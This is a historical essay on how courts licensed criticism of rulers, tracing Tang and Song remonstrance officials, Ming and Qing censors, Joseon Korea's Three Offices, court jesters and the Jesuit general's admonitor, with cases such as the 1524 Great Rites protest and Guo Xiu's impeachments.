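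Taizong also seems to have listened less as he grew older, and Wei told him so in 638. In the main collection of Taizong's court discussions, McMullen counted 86 occasions in a reign of 23 years when the emperor addressed his attendant officials as a group. Nearly a quarter of them fall in 627 and 628, about ten a year. Only ten come after 642, and none after 645. An editor chose which discussions to include, so these counts are only a rough guide to how often the meetings took place.

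Taizong cared about how people would remember him. Court diarists recorded what an emperor said and did, and he was not supposed to read their work. According to The World of Chinese, Taizong demanded to see the diaries in 635, and the historians refused at first but gave in after repeated requests. He had also brought the writing of history into the court. *Ordering Tang China* describes the history institute founded there in 629, close to the chancellery, and the books of political advice he commissioned from Wei and others.

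Wu Jing, who compiled the collection that McMullen counted, worked eighty years after Taizong's death under an emperor less fond of disagreement. He wanted to show how a great ruler treated his advisers, and he left out some awkward material, including a summer palace that Taizong ordered in 640. The palace reportedly took 1.9 million conscripted labourers. Taizong visited it the next year, found it hot and full of poisonous snakes, and had it dismantled. No protest against the palace survives in any source.

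Taizong's listening was not only for show. The same sources record his rages and Wei's complaint that he was getting worse, which writers who only wanted to praise him would have left out. And an emperor who wants a reputation for accepting criticism has to accept some. Taizong's vanity probably made Wei safer, because punishing him would have been embarrassing. It did less to make Taizong follow the advice, because he could earn the reputation by rewarding a critic in public and then build the palace anyway.

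### Hunting, palaces and other safe subjects

Officials with a duty to criticise could fulfil it without criticising anything that mattered. They warned Tang emperors or their heirs against too much hunting in 627, 631, 639, 650, 682, 712, 719 and 725. They said it disrupted farming, as poets had been saying since the Han dynasty several centuries earlier. McMullen finds it hard to believe that they were running any risk. Expensive clothes, erotic entertainments and lavish palaces were also traditional complaints. Emperors traditionally responded by giving the critic a present or declaring the criticism a true act of remonstrance.

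The invented adviser described earlier spoke, though it left him 3 worse off, because silence would have left him 4 worse off. If he can also choose his subject, a memorial against an unwise war is still worth −3, but one against hunting carries no risk and earns him some silk, worth 1. He writes about hunting, which fulfils his duty, and the emperor hears nothing about the war. Requiring a report every ten days could easily make this worse, since a critic with nothing safe and important to say still had to send something. A rule of 709 required people who wrote to the throne about the army or the state to stick to matters of substance and not to cite history wantonly, which suggests that emperors had been receiving memorials with too much history and too little substance.

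McMullen thinks the routine subjects had one use, which was to show officials how a new emperor took criticism. That is a sensible way to begin, but an emperor's patience with a lecture on hunting is weak evidence of how he will react to criticism of something he cares about. Even a conventional subject could become dangerous if the critic was specific. In 637 someone told Taizong that his demands for labour were no lighter than those of the hated Sui. The emperor called it slander, and Wei had to calm him down.

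Other subjects, including the crown prince's education and the emperor's religious interests, were sensitive from the start. In 819 Han Yu, an official and essayist, attacked Emperor Xianzong's plan to pay homage to a relic of the Buddha. Only his friends' pleas saved him from execution, and Xianzong banished him to the far south instead.

The Tang government forbade critics to sign memorials jointly in 785, explicitly linking the practice with factions, and banned it again in 844. Joint memorials might have made critics braver, because an emperor finds it harder to punish ten people than one. He also finds it harder to dismiss an objection as one man's eccentricity when ten people have signed it. The second ban suggests that people ignored the first, and censors and critics did meet in 799 to discuss an appointment they all disliked. Tang writers admired the man who remonstrated alone, which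 suited emperors because a lone critic was the easiest to ignore.

Emperors could also ignore advice from many officials at once. In 773, after a good harvest, Emperor Daizong worried that taxes were too heavy and asked his critics, censors and more senior officials for their opinions. More than a hundred replied within ten days, each with a different proposal. The emperor announced that he would read them all, but he kept them in the palace and nothing further happened.

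### Li Linfu closes the channel

Li Linfu, who dominated the government from 736 until his death in 752, ordered the official critics to report to the chief ministers before reporting to the emperor, and banished one who resisted. According to a story in the later histories, he advised the critics to consider the horses in the palace guard of honour, which were fed well while they stayed silent but lost their places if they neighed once.

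Li kept the critics' posts, salaries and duty as they were but changed who could punish them, since anyone who wanted to report misconduct by a chief minister now had to show Li the report first. This also hurt the emperor, Xuanzong, who had handed most of the work of government to Li and could no longer learn from the critics what Li was doing.

In 755, three years after Li died, the general An Lushan rebelled and nearly destroyed the dynasty. Tang commentators attributed such disasters to the silencing of critics. Their argument is plausible, but they were officials who wanted access to the emperor, and court historians blamed almost any catastrophe on a failure to remonstrate. It is safer to say that Xuanzong had made himself dependent on one man's account of events. His successor, Suzong, abolished Li's rule and brought in the regular sealed reports. By 766 another overbearing minister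 was in charge, and the official Yan Zhenqing was pleading with the next emperor not to let critics be silenced again.

### The Song Remonstrance Bureau

The Song dynasty (960–1279) gave its official critics a separate agency, the Remonstrance Bureau, in 1032. According to Hartman's *Sung Government and Politics*, Emperor Zhenzong told his advisers in 1017 about rumours that he disliked remonstrance. He ordered the creation of six posts for critics and six for censors, who policed the conduct of officials. He filled two of the twelve, and those appointments soon lapsed. Hartman thinks the order was largely public relations. Officials raised the idea again in 1023 as a way to check the chief councillors (the Song's chief ministers), and the bureau began work nine years later.

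Song rules dealt with many weaknesses of the Tang system. The critics' reports went straight to the emperor instead of through the chief councillors' office. Ordinary officials could comment only on their own area of work, but critics could address any policy. They didn't have to tell their superiors or colleagues what they were investigating, and censors and critics sometimes took opposite sides. Critics could not recommend other officials for jobs while in post, which gave them fewer favours to trade. Each critic had a monthly audience with the emperor, and from 1045 a critic with an urgent matter could take the next free appointment. From 1064 even the eunuchs and guards had to move out of earshot during these audiences.

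If the emperor rejected a critic's report, the critic was expected to resign and wait at home for punishment. In the 1050s Fan Zhen wrote nineteen reports urging Emperor Renzong, who had no surviving son, to name an heir. Renzong refused. Fan offered his resignation seven times, and Renzong rejected it each time. Fan's hair turned grey while he waited. The emperor praised his loyalty but did not name an heir until 1062.

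The critics and censors had more success against ministers. Hartman cites a count of 23 chief councillors forced from office by their accusations during the Northern Song, which ended in 1127. But this count measures influence over the emperor's subordinates, and he may sometimes have been glad of an excuse to remove them. Ouyang Xiu, a leading writer and former critic, observed in 1061 that under a harsh and suspicious ruler it was hard to criticise the ruler but easy to criticise his councillors. He thought the reverse was true under a lenient ruler, because the councillors became more sensitive to attack.

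Renzong was fairly lenient, but he had limits. In 1051 censors complained about the favours he was lavishing on the family of his favourite consort. He responded by making them apply to the chief councillors' secretariat before they could see him, which for a time kept them from raising any matter at audience. The rule resembled Li Linfu's, but the emperor imposed this one himself.

The critics were independent of the chief councillors but could still take sides in factional disputes. *Gentlemen versus Petty Men* traces how groups of officials came to claim that they were honest and their opponents self-seeking. In 1038 an edict condemned the many memorials supporting Fan Zhongyan's attacks on the chief councillor. Five years later Fan was in power, and Ouyang Xiu, now a critic, helped Fan's group stop a rival from taking charge of military affairs. The post went to one of their own. When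 the rival accused them of forming a faction, Ouyang replied in a 1044 essay that good men could form factions too.

A senior eunuch, Lan Yuanzhen, told the emperor in reply that if five or six allies each brought ten friends into government, they would hold all the important posts within a few years and nobody would dare to speak against them. Eunuchs were rivals of officials like Ouyang, so Lan was not neutral, but his argument was sound. A critic who belonged to the governing party had good reason to criticize its enemies while overlooking his friends' faults.

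### Acting on hearsay

Critics and censors could accuse an official based on information "heard on the wind", without a signed complaint or proof. By custom, the emperor did not ask where the information came from. This protected people who knew about misconduct but were afraid to sign a complaint. A clerk who had seen his superior take a bribe could tell a critic, who could then tell the emperor.

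Renzong restricted the practice in 1049 because he thought his officials were becoming too litigious. After that, accusations had to be signed, except for criticism of the court and matters of public welfare. Within six months a critic protested that few people now dared to accuse the powerful and that reports had dwindled. His protest is weak evidence that hearsay had worked, since he wanted the old rule back. Hartman also thinks the edict had little effect because its exemptions were so broad.

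In 1061 the head of the censors, Wang Chou, made the opposite complaint. He defended the use of hearsay, but warned that unscrupulous officials were feeding his office false stories to settle private scores, and he had too few staff to check them all. At his request, the emperor threatened to punish anyone who knowingly brought a false charge. This was a reasonable compromise in principle, though an honest informant who could not prove his story might still fear being accused of lying.

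Hearsay could also lead critics to raise matters far from public business. Around 1090, two officials told the regent, Empress Gao, that they had heard a rumour that the twelve-year-old Emperor Zhezong was already having sex. She assured them it was false.

### Unwelcome advice, influence and reprisal

| Case | Was the advice unwelcome? | Did it change the decision? | Did the adviser escape reprisal? |
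|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding Luoyang, 631 | Yes | Only for a time | Yes |
| Taizong's tower, 636 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replies on taxes, 773 | Probably some of it | No | Apparently |
| Relic of the Buddha, 819 | Yes | No | No, Han Yu was lucky to live |
| Naming Renzong's heir, 1050s | Yes | Not for years | Yes |
| Wang Anshi's reforms, 1068–71 | Yes | No | No, nineteen censors and critics lost their posts |

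The official posts did best on the first test. An official in charge of canals could hardly have submitted nineteen reports as Fan Zhen did. But Hartman warns that many anecdotes about independent critics in the Northern Song were invented later by scholars who wanted more freedom for themselves. The series of memorials about hunting helps correct the impression those anecdotes give.

The critics' influence was weaker, because the emperor did not have to respond to their arguments. He could keep a report and do nothing, which Song officials called "holding a report within". In 1088 and 1089 Empress Gao held back twenty accusations that one critic had made against a single councillor. Some protests did work. In 722 Xuanzong wanted a magistrate publicly beheaded. Officials persuaded him first to have the man flogged to death instead, and then to reduce the sentence to a hundred strokes and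 banishment.

Protection from reprisal depended on the ruler and, increasingly, on his chief minister. Wang Anshi, whose reforms of taxation and state lending divided the government, engineered those nineteen dismissals in three years. A censor complained in 1086 that under Wang his colleagues had stopped being the emperor's eyes and ears and become the "hawks and hounds of the chief councilor". Wang could not have secured the dismissals without the emperor, who had absolute authority over appointments and supported the reforms.

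A reorganisation in 1082 abolished the Remonstrance Bureau and returned the critics to the departments from which the Tang system had drawn them. The government briefly tried to restore their independence in 1129. By 1134 every post was vacant, and clerks were looking after the Bureau's seal and records.

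## What became of official critics in Ming and Qing China and Joseon Korea

Tang and Song governments mostly separated the critics, who told the emperor what he was doing wrong, from the censors, who accused officials of misconduct. Under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties, the same people did both jobs, so an official who disliked a policy could now object to it and also try to remove the minister who favoured it. Korea's Joseon dynasty (1392–1910) had separate offices for the two jobs, but in practice their work overlapped.

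The first Ming emperor also abolished the post of chief councillor in 1380 and decreed death for anyone who proposed bringing it back. After that, only the emperor had the authority to settle quarrels between officials, so they continued if he was a child or took no interest.

### The Great Rites protest of 1524

In 1521 the Zhengde emperor died childless, and officials brought his thirteen-year-old cousin to Beijing to succeed him as the Jiajing emperor. Yang Tinghe was the senior grand secretary, one of the officials who drafted edicts and in practice led the government. He wanted the boy to become the adopted son of his dead uncle, Zhengde's father. This would keep the line of succession unbroken, which mattered because the imperial clan had more than two thousand members, any of whom might otherwise claim the throne. But the boy would have had to call his own father, who had died two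 years earlier, his uncle, and he refused.

At first the officials prevailed. The grand secretaries sent some of the emperor's orders back unopened. When a fire broke out beside the palace of Zhengde's mother in February 1522, they told the emperor it showed that Heaven disapproved of the titles he had given his parents. Months of argument had not moved him, but he was a religious boy and now gave way.

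Yang let his colleagues know that anyone who opposed him on the matter would lose his post. When the emperor set the question as a topic in the palace examination, hoping for support, no candidate dared to take the emperor's side. Zhang Cong, who had just passed, supported the emperor a few weeks later, and Yang promoted him to a job in Nanjing, some 900 kilometres from the court.

The emperor reopened the dispute in 1524. In March the minister of rites handed him 82 submissions opposing his wishes, with about 250 signatures, and reported that only four officials supported him. Xi Shu, another supporter of the emperor, said that many officials disagreed with the majority but were afraid to say so. That summer more than seventy censors and other critics demanded the execution of Zhang and two of his allies, and the emperor gave the three men an armed guard.

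Zhang is an awkward case, like Croesus, who contradicted everyone else in the room and delighted the king. Zhang took a risk with his colleagues, but he was telling the emperor what he wanted to hear, and the emperor rewarded him with a senior academic post. He also had a respectable argument, so it would be unfair to call him a flatterer just because the emperor agreed with him. Ha shows in *Public Discourse and Private Sentiment* that the emperor's side could appeal to the dynasty's founder, who had changed the mourning rules to give more weight to natural feeling.

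By August Yang had resigned and the emperor had started arresting his critics. The emperor then ordered officials to drop a word from his mother's title that implied he had another, adoptive mother. On 14 August, 232 officials, about a tenth of the staff of Beijing's government offices, knelt outside the audience hall for four hours and chanted the names of earlier emperors. The China Project's *The importance of succession ritual in China, then and now* (2022) describes how, when the emperor told them to leave, they ran to the palace doors, pounded on them and wailed. Officials he had sent to disperse the crowd joined it.

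The guards arrested the protesters. The emperor let the most senior and most junior go, and five days later had 134 men of middle rank beaten. Seventeen died. He demoted, transferred, exiled or dismissed the others. The ceremony that had provoked the protest went ahead the next day as he wished.

Tang emperors had banned joint memorials, but Jiajing was able to punish officials who protested as a group. Of the 232 who knelt, more than half were beaten and about one in fourteen died. The China Project cites the historian Carney Fisher's view that Ming officials liked to think they held some share of power. They had an acknowledged duty to correct the emperor, but he controlled the guards and, once Yang was gone, appointments.

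### The Donglin officials and Wei Zhongxian

A century later the critics were themselves part of a faction, the Donglin. The movement grew out of lectures at an academy of the same name near Shanghai, refounded in 1604 (Dardess 2002, *Blood and History in China*). Its leaders taught that people should form moral convictions and stick to them whatever the consequences, and they worked to get their sympathisers into key government posts.

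Many of those sympathisers were among the Ming's 170 or so "speaking officials", whose duties included criticising the emperor's mistakes. A speaking official who attacked a rival of the Donglin was both doing his job and helping his friends, and nobody, perhaps not even the official himself, could easily tell which was his motive. By custom, an accused official stayed at home and offered to resign, so even a weak charge could stop him working for a while.

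The Jurchens, later called Manchus, destroyed Ming armies in the north-east in 1619 and won again in 1621 and 1622. Moderates in the Donglin faction wanted everyone to set other disputes aside. The radicals argued that China could not be saved until the young Tianqi emperor led a moral revival, and they turned three disputes over events in the imperial household into matters of life and death. Their opponents gathered around Wei Zhongxian, the emperor's favourite eunuch.

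In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior censor, accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian of twenty-four crimes, but the emperor kept Wei. The next year police took Yang to Beijing, past crowds who wept and gave money for him, and he died in prison. Wei's men tortured other leading critics to death and purged the rest of the Donglin faction from government. When police came to Suzhou for one of the critics in 1626, the townspeople rioted, but the Donglin men gave themselves up. Dardess points out that even while the emperor's jailers were killing them, they never questioned his right to decide.

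The purge ended only when the emperor died in September 1627. Wei killed himself soon afterwards, and the survivors in turn impeached his followers. One censor, Huang Zongchang, impeached more than a hundred of them. Huang was later impeached himself, partly in revenge.

Dardess thinks that the radicals' moral certainty made any compromise look corrupt and left their opponents little choice except to fight. The historian Charles Hucker helps to explain why. In his view, censors saw themselves as speaking for the inherited Confucian tradition rather than for the emperor or the majority. Someone who believes that he speaks for a tradition cannot easily give up part of it in return for a vote on the military budget. But Dardess rightly does not treat the two sides as equally violent, because Wei's men broke people's bones while the Donglin wrote memorials.

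Many people under the Qing believed that the quarrel brought down the Ming, and Guy agrees that the accusations paralysed the late Ming court and contributed to its fall. But the Manchus had an obvious interest in blaming the Ming for its own conquest. Wei's faction also won the dynasty's first victory over the Jurchens in 1626, in the middle of the purge, and rebellions inside China did much of the later damage. The feud probably made these threats harder to deal with, but nobody knows how much harder.

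### Kangxi looks for a critic

The Manchus kept the Censorate, the main office of censors, but gave it less freedom to act. A Qing censor sent his accusations to the emperor under seal and could not legally investigate them himself. The emperor decided how serious each accusation was, whether to have it investigated, and what the punishment should be. *Three Impeachments* (Guy 2024) follows one censor through this system under the Kangxi emperor (r. 1661–1722).

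During a drought in the early summer of 1687, the Kangxi emperor asked officials to tell him what was wrong with his government. Most replied that nothing was wrong. Dong Han, who held an unranked post at the imperial observatory, wrote that the emperor should listen more to people further down. Kangxi said many others would have been afraid to write some of what Dong had written, and he told his senior officials to discuss it.

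Mingzhu, the leading grand secretary, replied that afternoon. He said that the emperor met his counsellors every day, had never relied on his own judgement alone and had never punished anyone for a memorial. The channels for criticism had never been closed, he argued, so there was no need to open them. This flattered Kangxi for his willingness to listen, while implying that he need listen only to Mingzhu and his colleagues. Tang Bin, a senior official, blocked an attempt to suppress Dong's memorial.

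Kangxi had reason to doubt Mingzhu's assurances. About three months earlier, he had excused censors from attending his audiences because they rarely spoke there. When he came back from his autumn hunt, he announced that censors could once more accuse officials on hearsay, since nobody who had taken a bribe would admit it. He blamed the regents of his childhood for stopping the practice, but Guy found that Kangxi himself had attacked it in 1679, just after he had removed Mingzhu's predecessor and wanted the accusations to die down.

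The edict of 1687 hardly changed the law. Censors could already report rumours, and they still risked facing charges if a rumour proved false. But they could take the edict as a hint that the emperor was receptive to such reports. Mingzhu objected that hearsay had let factions grow out of control in the last years of the Ming. His argument was reasonable, though he also had personal reasons for making it. Kangxi replied, "Noted." A few weeks later a censor accused a provincial governor of extortion, and Kangxi praised the censor and ordered his promotion.

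### Guo Xiu's three impeachments

Guo Xiu was a new censor who had spent seven years as a district magistrate, where he once knocked a bribe collector into a canal. In February 1688 he accused Jin Fu, the director of the Yellow River works, of spending millions to no purpose and seizing farmers' land. *Three Impeachments* describes the audience at which he presented the charge. The Kangxi emperor asked the other censors whether they had no consciences. He then asked Guo whether the memorial mentioned anyone at court who interfered in river business, and Guo said it did not.

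About ten days later Guo submitted one that did. In it he accused Mingzhu of altering the emperor's orders as he wrote them up, selling provincial posts and taking a share of the river money. Guo also accused him of controlling the Censorate. He wrote that Mingzhu and an ally took bribes for assigning censors to cases and made censors show them memorials before the emperor saw them. Li Linfu had imposed much the same rule on the Tang critics nine centuries earlier.

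Kangxi dismissed Mingzhu and three of the other four grand secretaries without any investigation. He promoted Guo repeatedly, until Guo headed the Censorate. A courtier later alleged that the emperor had drafted the charges himself and had Gao Shiqi, his calligraphy tutor, pass them to Guo. This seems unlikely, because Gao was one of Guo's next targets. But Kangxi had certainly encouraged the attack, and another official had already told him in confidence about Mingzhu's corruption. In one story, Kangxi asked Gao why nobody had spoken up before, and Gao answered that everyone fears death.

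If the emperor already knew, he may have wanted a censor to confirm it, since a ruler surrounded by factions has reason to doubt any single informant. He may also have wanted someone else to make the accusation in writing. Either way, although Guo's attack on Mingzhu was dangerous, it is weaker evidence of candour towards a patron than it looks, because Kangxi had practically asked for it.

Guo made his third impeachment, in 1689, without being asked. He accused Gao and two other scholars, who read and wrote poetry with the emperor in his private study, of selling their influence. Kangxi dismissed them but made no comment on the impeachment, and Guo's enemies saw a chance to attack him.

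The governor of Guo's home province, himself under accusation, revealed that Guo had signed a private letter recommending local officials for promotion. This was a real fault in the head of the Censorate, and Kangxi demoted Guo five ranks. The next governor, Foron, was one of the allies of Mingzhu whom Guo had named. He charged that Guo's father was an anti-Manchu rebel, but the rebel was in fact a distant relative. *Three Impeachments* recounts that Kangxi was inclined to believe Guo but suggested that he retire. In 1691 officials in the province where Guo had been a magistrate held him under house arrest for a month over money missing from the district treasury, then cleared him.

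Guo stayed out of office until 1700, when Kangxi made him a governor-general, and he lost that post too in 1703. Jin Fu was running the river works again by 1692. Gao was back in the emperor's study in 1694. Mingzhu never recovered his old position, but he kept his fortune and went on the emperor's Mongolian campaigns. Jin Fu's secretary, Chen Huang, a commoner without a degree, fared worst and died in prison.

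Guy thinks the censors' lack of legal protection is essential to understanding what happened to Guo. Kangxi valued information more than any one censor's career. Guy partly defends Kangxi, arguing that an emperor could never be sure he knew everything, and that Guo's enemies would probably have kept attacking even if Kangxi had stood by him. I find the second point too generous. Kangxi could remove four grand secretaries without an inquiry, so he could surely have kept a vengeful governor away from one retired censor.

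Other censors could see that accusing a powerful man was safe when the emperor had hinted that he wanted it, and much less safe otherwise. Guy notes that censors were not deeply involved in Qing politics, except in a handful of episodes. Kangxi also collected secret reports from individual officials, which gave him information without a public quarrel.

### The Three Offices of Joseon Korea

The Joseon government adapted the Chinese system into three bodies. The Office of the Inspector-General watched officials for corruption and incompetence. The Office of the Censors-General, with only five members, criticised the king, reviewed his important decrees and could ask him to withdraw them. The Office of Special Advisors, founded in 1463, ran the royal library and took part in the king's lessons in history and Confucian philosophy.

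Those lessons were a clever arrangement because they generally took place three times a day, and a discussion of an ancient king's mistakes turned easily into one about the present king's. While a cautious Tang critic could wait for a better moment to raise a subject, the lessons regularly put a Korean adviser in front of the king with a text to discuss.

The officials were fairly young and junior, as in China, and had passed the higher civil service examination. The government checked their characters and families more strictly than those of other appointees. It excluded sons of concubines and sons of officials impeached for corruption, which kept out some able people for no good reason. Those appointed had great prestige and one of the quickest routes to the top of the government, so, like the Tang critics, they had a lot to lose.

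Some historians think Joseon's official critics restrained kings more than Chinese censors restrained emperors. The inspectors and censors often acted together to get a decision reversed. They could hold up appointments and new laws, and by the late fifteenth century they formed a third centre of power alongside the king and his ministers. Some historians also credit them with preventing the rise of a Korean equivalent of Wei Zhongxian, though a smaller palace with fewer eunuchs would also help to explain why there was none.

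King Yeonsangun saw the offices as a threat, purged their members twice, then abolished two of them and cut back the third. The offices could not stop him, but officials and soldiers overthrew him in 1506, and his successor, Jungjong, restored them. They were useful to him at the time because he needed allies against the powerful men who had put him on the throne.

The reformer Cho Gwangjo used the offices to attack those men, and had many of them stripped of their rewards. Jungjong grew tired of Cho, turned on him and his followers in 1519, and afterwards had him put to death. Historians traditionally described such purges as fights between young scholars in the Three Offices and an older elite in the ministries. Some now see them as attempts by kings to weaken the offices. If they are right, the purges are evidence that the offices had influence, since a king has no need to purge people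 he can ignore, but also that this influence did not protect the people who worked there.

The case against the Three Offices is that factions fought for control of them and used them to attack rivals. A middle-ranking official in the Ministry of Personnel had a large say in who joined the Offices, and by custom he helped to choose his own successor. This protected the critics from the king and his chief ministers, but it also made his job one of the most desirable in the country. In 1575 a quarrel over who should hold it split officials into two parties, the Easterners and the Westerners, whose successors fought each other for generations, often through accusations from the Three Offices.

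### Reprisal, appointments and solidarity

| | Protection from reprisal | Control of appointments | Solidarity among critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming | Custom, which emperors broke with beatings and prison | The emperor, with factions competing to place their allies | Strong within a faction, and partly enforced by threats |
| Qing, 1680s | Custom, which lasted while the critic was useful | Largely Mingzhu, until the emperor removed him | Weak, and Guo acted alone |
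| Joseon | Somewhat stronger custom, with repeated purges | Partly a middle-ranking official outside the king's inner circle | Strong, until parties divided the critics |

Solidarity gives critics courage, but it can make their advice less informative. Suppose 60 of 100 officials oppose a plan, and anyone who refuses to sign a petition against it will lose his career. The king receives 100 signatures. He would have received the same 100 if only 20 officials had opposed the plan, so he learns very little by counting them. Jiajing was in something like this position in 1524, and his supporters told him so. Guo's memorials did not have this problem because he wrote them alone, but he also had no one to support him when his enemies attacked him.

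The Korean way of choosing critics looks better than the Chinese one, because a king or minister could not just fill the offices with his friends. However, it shifted the struggle for control to the post responsible for choosing the critics. The Venetians had a similar rule and fewer of these troubles, perhaps because a large assembly elected the doge's councillors, so no single official's post was worth fighting over.

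Korean critics may have been protected from reprisal less by their offices than by the society around them. Great families held land and government posts for generations, so a dismissed critic often had a comfortable home to return to and relatives still at court. Every later king also knew that officials had deposed two kings, in 1506 and 1623. Ming emperors did not have to worry that their censors would depose them.

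The two countries even had the same argument, and Ha compares the two disputes. Injo, whom the coup of 1623 put on the throne, also wanted to raise his dead father to royal rank, and many of his officials objected on much the same grounds as Yang Tinghe. Injo got his way in 1632, as Jiajing had, but apparently without having anyone beaten to death. In this one comparison, Korean critics were safer than Chinese ones but no more persuasive.

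## Licensing one person to speak freely: court jesters and the Jesuit admonitor

The Chinese and Korean governments gave the right to criticise a ruler to dozens of officials, who formed parties and fought over the posts. Some patrons have instead let a single person ignore the usual rules of deference, as kings did with their jesters. The Jesuits, a Catholic religious order founded by Ignatius of Loyola and approved by the pope in 1540, had a more solemn equivalent, an admonitor whose job was to tell their head, the superior general, his faults.

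### Why a fool might be safe

A jester could come from almost any background. Richard Tarlton was supposedly minding his father's pigs when a servant of the Earl of Leicester heard him talk and took him to the court of Elizabeth I. Other jesters had physical or mental disabilities, which courtiers found funny.

Beatrice Otto, in *Fools Are Everywhere*, compares jesters in Europe, China, India, Persia and elsewhere, and argues that advising was at least as important a part of their work as entertaining. A fool had low status and took no part in court politics, so the king had little reason to suspect him of seeking promotion or helping a faction. Joking softened the criticism and let the king laugh and change his mind without seeming to give way. The fool also looked ridiculous, so he did not seem to be judging the king from above.

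In one technique Otto describes, the jester agrees with a foolish plan so enthusiastically that the ruler sees what is wrong with it. The Chinese historian Sima Qian tells a story about the Second Emperor of Qin (ruled 210 to 207 BC), who wanted to lacquer the walls of his capital. His jester called it a splendid idea. He said it would be expensive for the people, but the walls would be too slippery for an enemy to climb. The only difficulty would be building a shed big enough for the walls to dry in. The emperor laughed and dropped the plan.

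Otto also writes that jesters had little to lose by candour apart from liberty, livelihood and occasionally life. Those are serious losses, and a fool usually had no land, family connections or other patron, so he depended on the king even more than a minister did. If he was safer than a minister, it was because his job required him to tease people, whereas a minister could be discreet for thirty years and retire with honour.

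When a jester criticized the king through a joke, the king could forgive the remark more easily, but he could also ignore it more easily.

### Funny remarks and changed decisions

Otto finds that in the Chinese records rulers heeded or rewarded a jester's warnings far more often than they ignored or punished them. She quotes a sceptic who thinks the fool as royal counsellor is largely a myth, and that responsible, official jesters existed only in a few periods, such as Italy in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Otto replies that the idea, even if it is a myth, must be older than Erasmus, and she points to her many examples. An old belief can still be false, so her case depends on the examples.

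Her appendix lists 334 named fools, but counting the stories about them is a poor way to judge how often jesters succeeded. Nobody had a reason to write down jokes that only amused a patron, so failures are as likely to be missing from these stories as from those about other advisers.

Storytellers also moved good stories from one fool to another. Otto tells of Claus Narr, a goose-boy in fifteenth-century Saxony, who strangled his goslings by tucking their necks through his belt. Jamie Fleeman, a Scottish laird's fool in the eighteenth century, strangled his geese with straw rope. A joke about turning down a jester's post is attributed to both Paul Wüst, a German, and Henry VIII's fool Will Somers.

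In many of the stories, the jester gives no advice. When a sixth-century Chinese emperor sentenced the jester Moving Bucket to death, the jester pointed out that his head would be useless to the emperor and that losing it would hurt. The emperor let him go, but the joke changed no policy. The Persian jester Karim Shir'ei came closer to politics. When the shah asked whether food was short, he said it must be, since His Majesty was eating only five times a day. Otto's account does not mention any effect on the food supply.

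The best-known European example concerns the battle of Sluys in June 1340, when the English destroyed the French fleet. The Garden of Forking Paths' *Why We Need Fools* repeats the usual version, in which King Philip VI's fool broke the news by calling the English cowards for not daring to jump into the water like the brave French.

The story seems to go back to Thomas Walsingham, an English monk at St Albans who wrote some forty years or more after the battle. He had no obvious way of knowing what a fool had said to the king of France, and his readers would have enjoyed a joke at the expense of the French. Even if the story is true, the fool was delivering news of a fleet already sunk, and Philip had no decision to change.

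The same article calls George Buchanan the jester of James VI of Scotland, but he was the young king's tutor and one of the most distinguished scholars in Europe. Later popular booklets turned him into a jester. In the story, Buchanan noticed that the king signed papers without reading them, so he slipped in one that made Buchanan king for fifteen days. Since Buchanan was not a jester, the story is not an example of a jester improving a ruler's habits.

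Tarlton died in 1588, and his reputation for frankness also comes from later writers who never knew him. Thomas Fuller wrote in 1662 that Tarlton told Elizabeth more of her faults than most of her chaplains did. But according to Edmund Bohun, writing in 1693, Tarlton once pointed at Walter Raleigh and said that the knave commanded the queen. When he went on to complain of Leicester's power, she banned jesters from her table. Bohun's story suggests that a fool could joke about the queen's own faults but not about the men she relied on.

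### Archibald Armstrong loses his coat

Contemporary documents record the career of Archibald Armstrong, a Scot who was jester to James I of England (James VI of Scotland) and then to his son Charles I. He collected gifts and grants at court and became fairly rich, so he was not an outsider with no career to advance. Otto quotes a book that credits Armstrong with almost as much power as a regent, but it dates from 1740, more than a century after James's death.

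In 1637 Charles and William Laud, the Archbishop of Canterbury, imposed a new prayer book on Scotland. Riots broke out in Edinburgh, and by early March 1638 Scots were signing a national covenant to resist it. In the popular story, Armstrong then met Laud on his way to a council meeting and asked him who was the fool now. A letter-writer of the time reported instead that Armstrong got drunk in a Westminster tavern and called the archbishop a monk, a rogue and a traitor.

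Laud complained to the council, with the king present. On 11 March Charles, with the council's advice, ordered that Armstrong have his coat pulled over his head, lose his place and leave the court. The order cites two witnesses to Armstrong's scandalous words against the archbishop. The council also meant to send him before Star Chamber, a court that could impose savage punishments, but Laud asked the king to let the matter rest.

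Armstrong was right that the policy was going badly, but his unwelcome criticism did not change it. Charles withdrew the prayer book that September because of Scottish opposition, and was at war with the Scots the following year. Armstrong lost his job, although he could afford to retire to the north of England. Few stories survive about his successor, Muckle John.

A king can overlook an insult to himself, but Armstrong had insulted the king's chief adviser during a crisis, and that adviser could demand redress. The joke about the prayer book was dangerous because everyone understood it as a comment on policy, which is what a fool's licence is supposed to protect.

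### The general's admonitor

The superior general of the Jesuits holds office for life. He appoints the provincials, who run the order's provinces, and can send any member anywhere. Jesuits are supposed to obey him as someone who holds the place of Christ. Ignatius, the first general, wrote most of these powers into the order's Constitutions. The general congregation, an assembly of delegates that elects the general, approved the text in 1558, two years after Ignatius died.

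Ignatius also required the Jesuits to keep someone near the general who had a duty, after praying and judging it right, to admonish him "with due modesty and humility" about himself or his government. This could be the general's confessor or someone else the order appointed. Later rules made the admonitor a separate office, filled by election in the general congregation. The Institute of Jesuit Sources' *The Constitutions of the Society of Jesus and Their Complementary Norms* (1996) prints Ignatius's text alongside the current rules.

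Under Part IX of the Society of Jesus' current norms, the admonitor must be an experienced senior member, neither credulous nor timid. He should also be acceptable to the general. That requirement could easily lead to the choice of someone too agreeable, but a general is more likely to listen to an admonitor he finds acceptable.

Besides the admonitor, the general has four assistants, whom the congregation elects to watch over him. Ignatius made them responsible for his spending, his health and even his food and clothing. The general may not send them far away without a serious reason, so he can't use distant postings to punish criticism, as Chinese emperors did. Every three months the senior assistant must ask the others whether the general needs a warning, and if at least half think so, they have to give one. Because he has to ask on a schedule, nobody needs courage to raise the subject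 or has to explain why it came up.

For grave offences, such as taking college funds for himself or teaching false doctrine, a congregation can depose the general by a majority of more than two thirds. Ignatius told the delegates to discuss other business if the general's faults proved less serious, so that people would think they had met for that. Like the fool's joke, this allowed a superior to accept correction without public embarrassment.

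The general cannot abolish these offices, since only a general congregation can make laws for the whole order. But he can replace an assistant or admonitor who dies, or whom he judges unworthy after consulting the assistants. A majority of the assistants and provincials must approve his choice, but he appointed the provincials himself. No congregation met between 1616 and 1645, the year the general Muzio Vitelleschi died. After that long without a congregation, a general may well have chosen the people meant to watch him.

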